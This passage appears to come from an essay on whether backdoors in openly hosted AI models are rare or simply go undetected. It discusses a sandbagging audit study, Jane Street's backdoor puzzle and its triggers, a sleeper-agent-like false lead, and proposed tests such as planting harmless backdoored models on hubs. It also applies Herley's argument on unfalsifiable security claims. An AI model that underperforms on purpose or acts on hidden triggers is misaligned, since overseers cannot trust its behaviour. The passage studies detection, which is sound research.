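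The searchers' access to a model also matters. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, the searchers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests by sending prompts alone.

The hardest public trial so far was a puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026, with backdoors in three very large models and one small warm-up model. Entrants got the full weights, and the organisers had apparently spent 20,000 hours of GPU time on the training, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. About 15 people solved the warm-up, whose trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Three people found the trigger of one large model, a starting position for the Game of Life (a simple simulation on a grid) drawn in letters and dots. Nobody fully identified the triggers of the other two. *My attempt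 at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports these results from Jane Street's update.

The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, which inspectors of a public hub would not know, yet two out of three backdoors were not found. The number of serious entrants is unknown, so this result doesn't give a detection rate, but it is hard to reconcile with an *s* of 0.8 for triggers this strange.

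Searches for backdoors also turn up false leads. tushard found that one of the models normally wrote a login function that hashed passwords, but compared plain-text passwords when a system message gave the year as 2025. It did the same for 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not for 2026. The behaviour recurred on repeated runs and looked almost exactly like the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues described. But Jane Street hadn't planted it, and putting "Hello." in the same position had the same effect. Someone who found this behaviour in a model from a public hub could easily have reported it as the first real backdoor attack.

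Trials like these measure *s*. The same method could measure *q* directly for public hubs, at little cost. With a hub's consent, researchers could upload fine-tuned models with a harmless payload, such as Mada's extra line that prints a word to a log, and wait for strangers to find and report them. If 30 such models drew no report in a year, *q* over a year would be below about 10% for that kind of backdoor. With 300, it would be below 1%. The hub would have to keep the test secret from its security staff. Because people would be downloading models with a hidden behaviour, researchers should keep the payload trivial and publish the list of models afterwards.

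### What each test predicts

| Test | If attacks are rare | If attacks are common but nobody finds them | If people find them and keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trials with planted backdoors | No prediction about attackers, but a high detection rate would make silence count for more | Searchers miss most backdoors, especially those built to evade them | Searchers do well |
| Harmless backdoored models on a public hub | No prediction about attackers, but prompt reports would make silence count for more | Nobody reports them | The hub removes some without saying why |
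| Mass scans of weights | No confirmed backdoor, even with a scanner that did well in blind trials | Several confirmed backdoors in models that nobody had complained about | Some backdoors that a developer or hub turns out to have known about |
| Old models rescanned with new tools | Nothing, even in files that are years old | Backdoors with upload dates spread over years | Backdoors in files that a developer withdrew without explanation |
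| Seized attacker tools or plans | No poisoned training sets, or notes that weigh up backdoors and choose malware | Poisoned training sets and lists of triggers | Messages about victims who found the backdoor and said nothing |

Rescanning is the easiest of these to postpone. Companies delete their logs after a few months, but a model file from 2024 will be just as informative in 2028, when scanners may be much better. Bilge and Dumitras similarly searched records that Symantec already had, and more than doubled the number of known cases. But attackers and hubs delete repositories, so somebody has to keep copies of removed models as well as popular ones. If any backdoors found were all recent, that would suggest that attackers had only just started.

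Mass scanning would be easiest on platforms that already check the models they host. Microsoft scans high-visibility models on its Foundry platform for malware, but not the obscure uploads where an anonymous attacker is more likely to start.

Seized plans are the only item in the table that could distinguish attackers who see no gain in backdoors from attackers who want one but find malware easier. A chat log in which a criminal group discusses the cost of fine-tuning and goes back to stealing cookies would be stronger evidence on this point than any number of scans. The RAND study drew on this kind of source, a collection held by people who knew what was in it. The closest evidence for backdoors so far is the second-hand report that Genians found no poisoned datasets among the North Korean groups it examined, but that covers only a few groups.

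### Claims that nothing could refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why arguments like this one tend to go on forever. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because an attack may come tomorrow. A claim of the form "you need this measure to be secure" is therefore unfalsifiable, because refuting it would require observing that a system without the measure is secure. Herley mentions that he had used a six-letter, lower-case password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't refute the claim that he needs a stronger password, since somebody might guess his next week.

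Herley concludes that defences accumulate and nobody can rank them, because a new attack can always justify adding a defence but no observation can justify removing one. A rule that every company must scan the weights of every model could become another defence that nobody can justify removing. Comparing companies that scan with companies that don't may not show whether scanning works. Herley notes that two groups can fare equally well because attackers had an easier way in, or because the attack is so rare that a difference would take millions of users and several years to show. Both reasons fit neural backdoors rather well.

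People who believe that hidden backdoors are already widespread are more obviously open to the criticism that their claim is unfalsifiable. If they name no date, kind of model or method of detection, they can explain every empty scan by saying that the attackers evaded it. A phrase such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" (Herley's example) can fit any result.

One confirmed attack would disprove the sceptics' claim that "nobody does this", so it looks easier to test than the claim that attacks are hidden. But Herley's argument assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. If they don't, he writes, no claim about outcomes can be refuted. For example, everyone might take a deliberately omitted access check for a programmer's mistake. A sceptic can abuse the four tests for a confirmed attack in the same way, by dismissing a model's odd behaviour as a side effect of training,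 a backdoored upload as somebody's research, and so on for every candidate.

Herley's remedy is to state under what conditions, and over what period, the claim should make a visible difference. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly proposes that security claims in general should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. A statement such as "this scanner catches every backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase" is useful because a single missed backdoor of that kind would disprove it.

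Both sides could make claims that a scan could disprove. Someone who thinks attacks are hidden might claim that at least one in 1,000 of the coding models uploaded to Hugging Face in 2026 has a backdoor of a kind that a scanner caught 50% of the time in blind trials. A random scan of 10,000 of those models should then find about five or more, and would find none less than 1% of the time. A sceptic might claim that the share is below one in 10,000. The same scan should then find at most one or so, and would find three or more confirmed cases less than 2% of the time. The scan wouldn't cover models inside ministries and companies, so either side could still be wrong about those.
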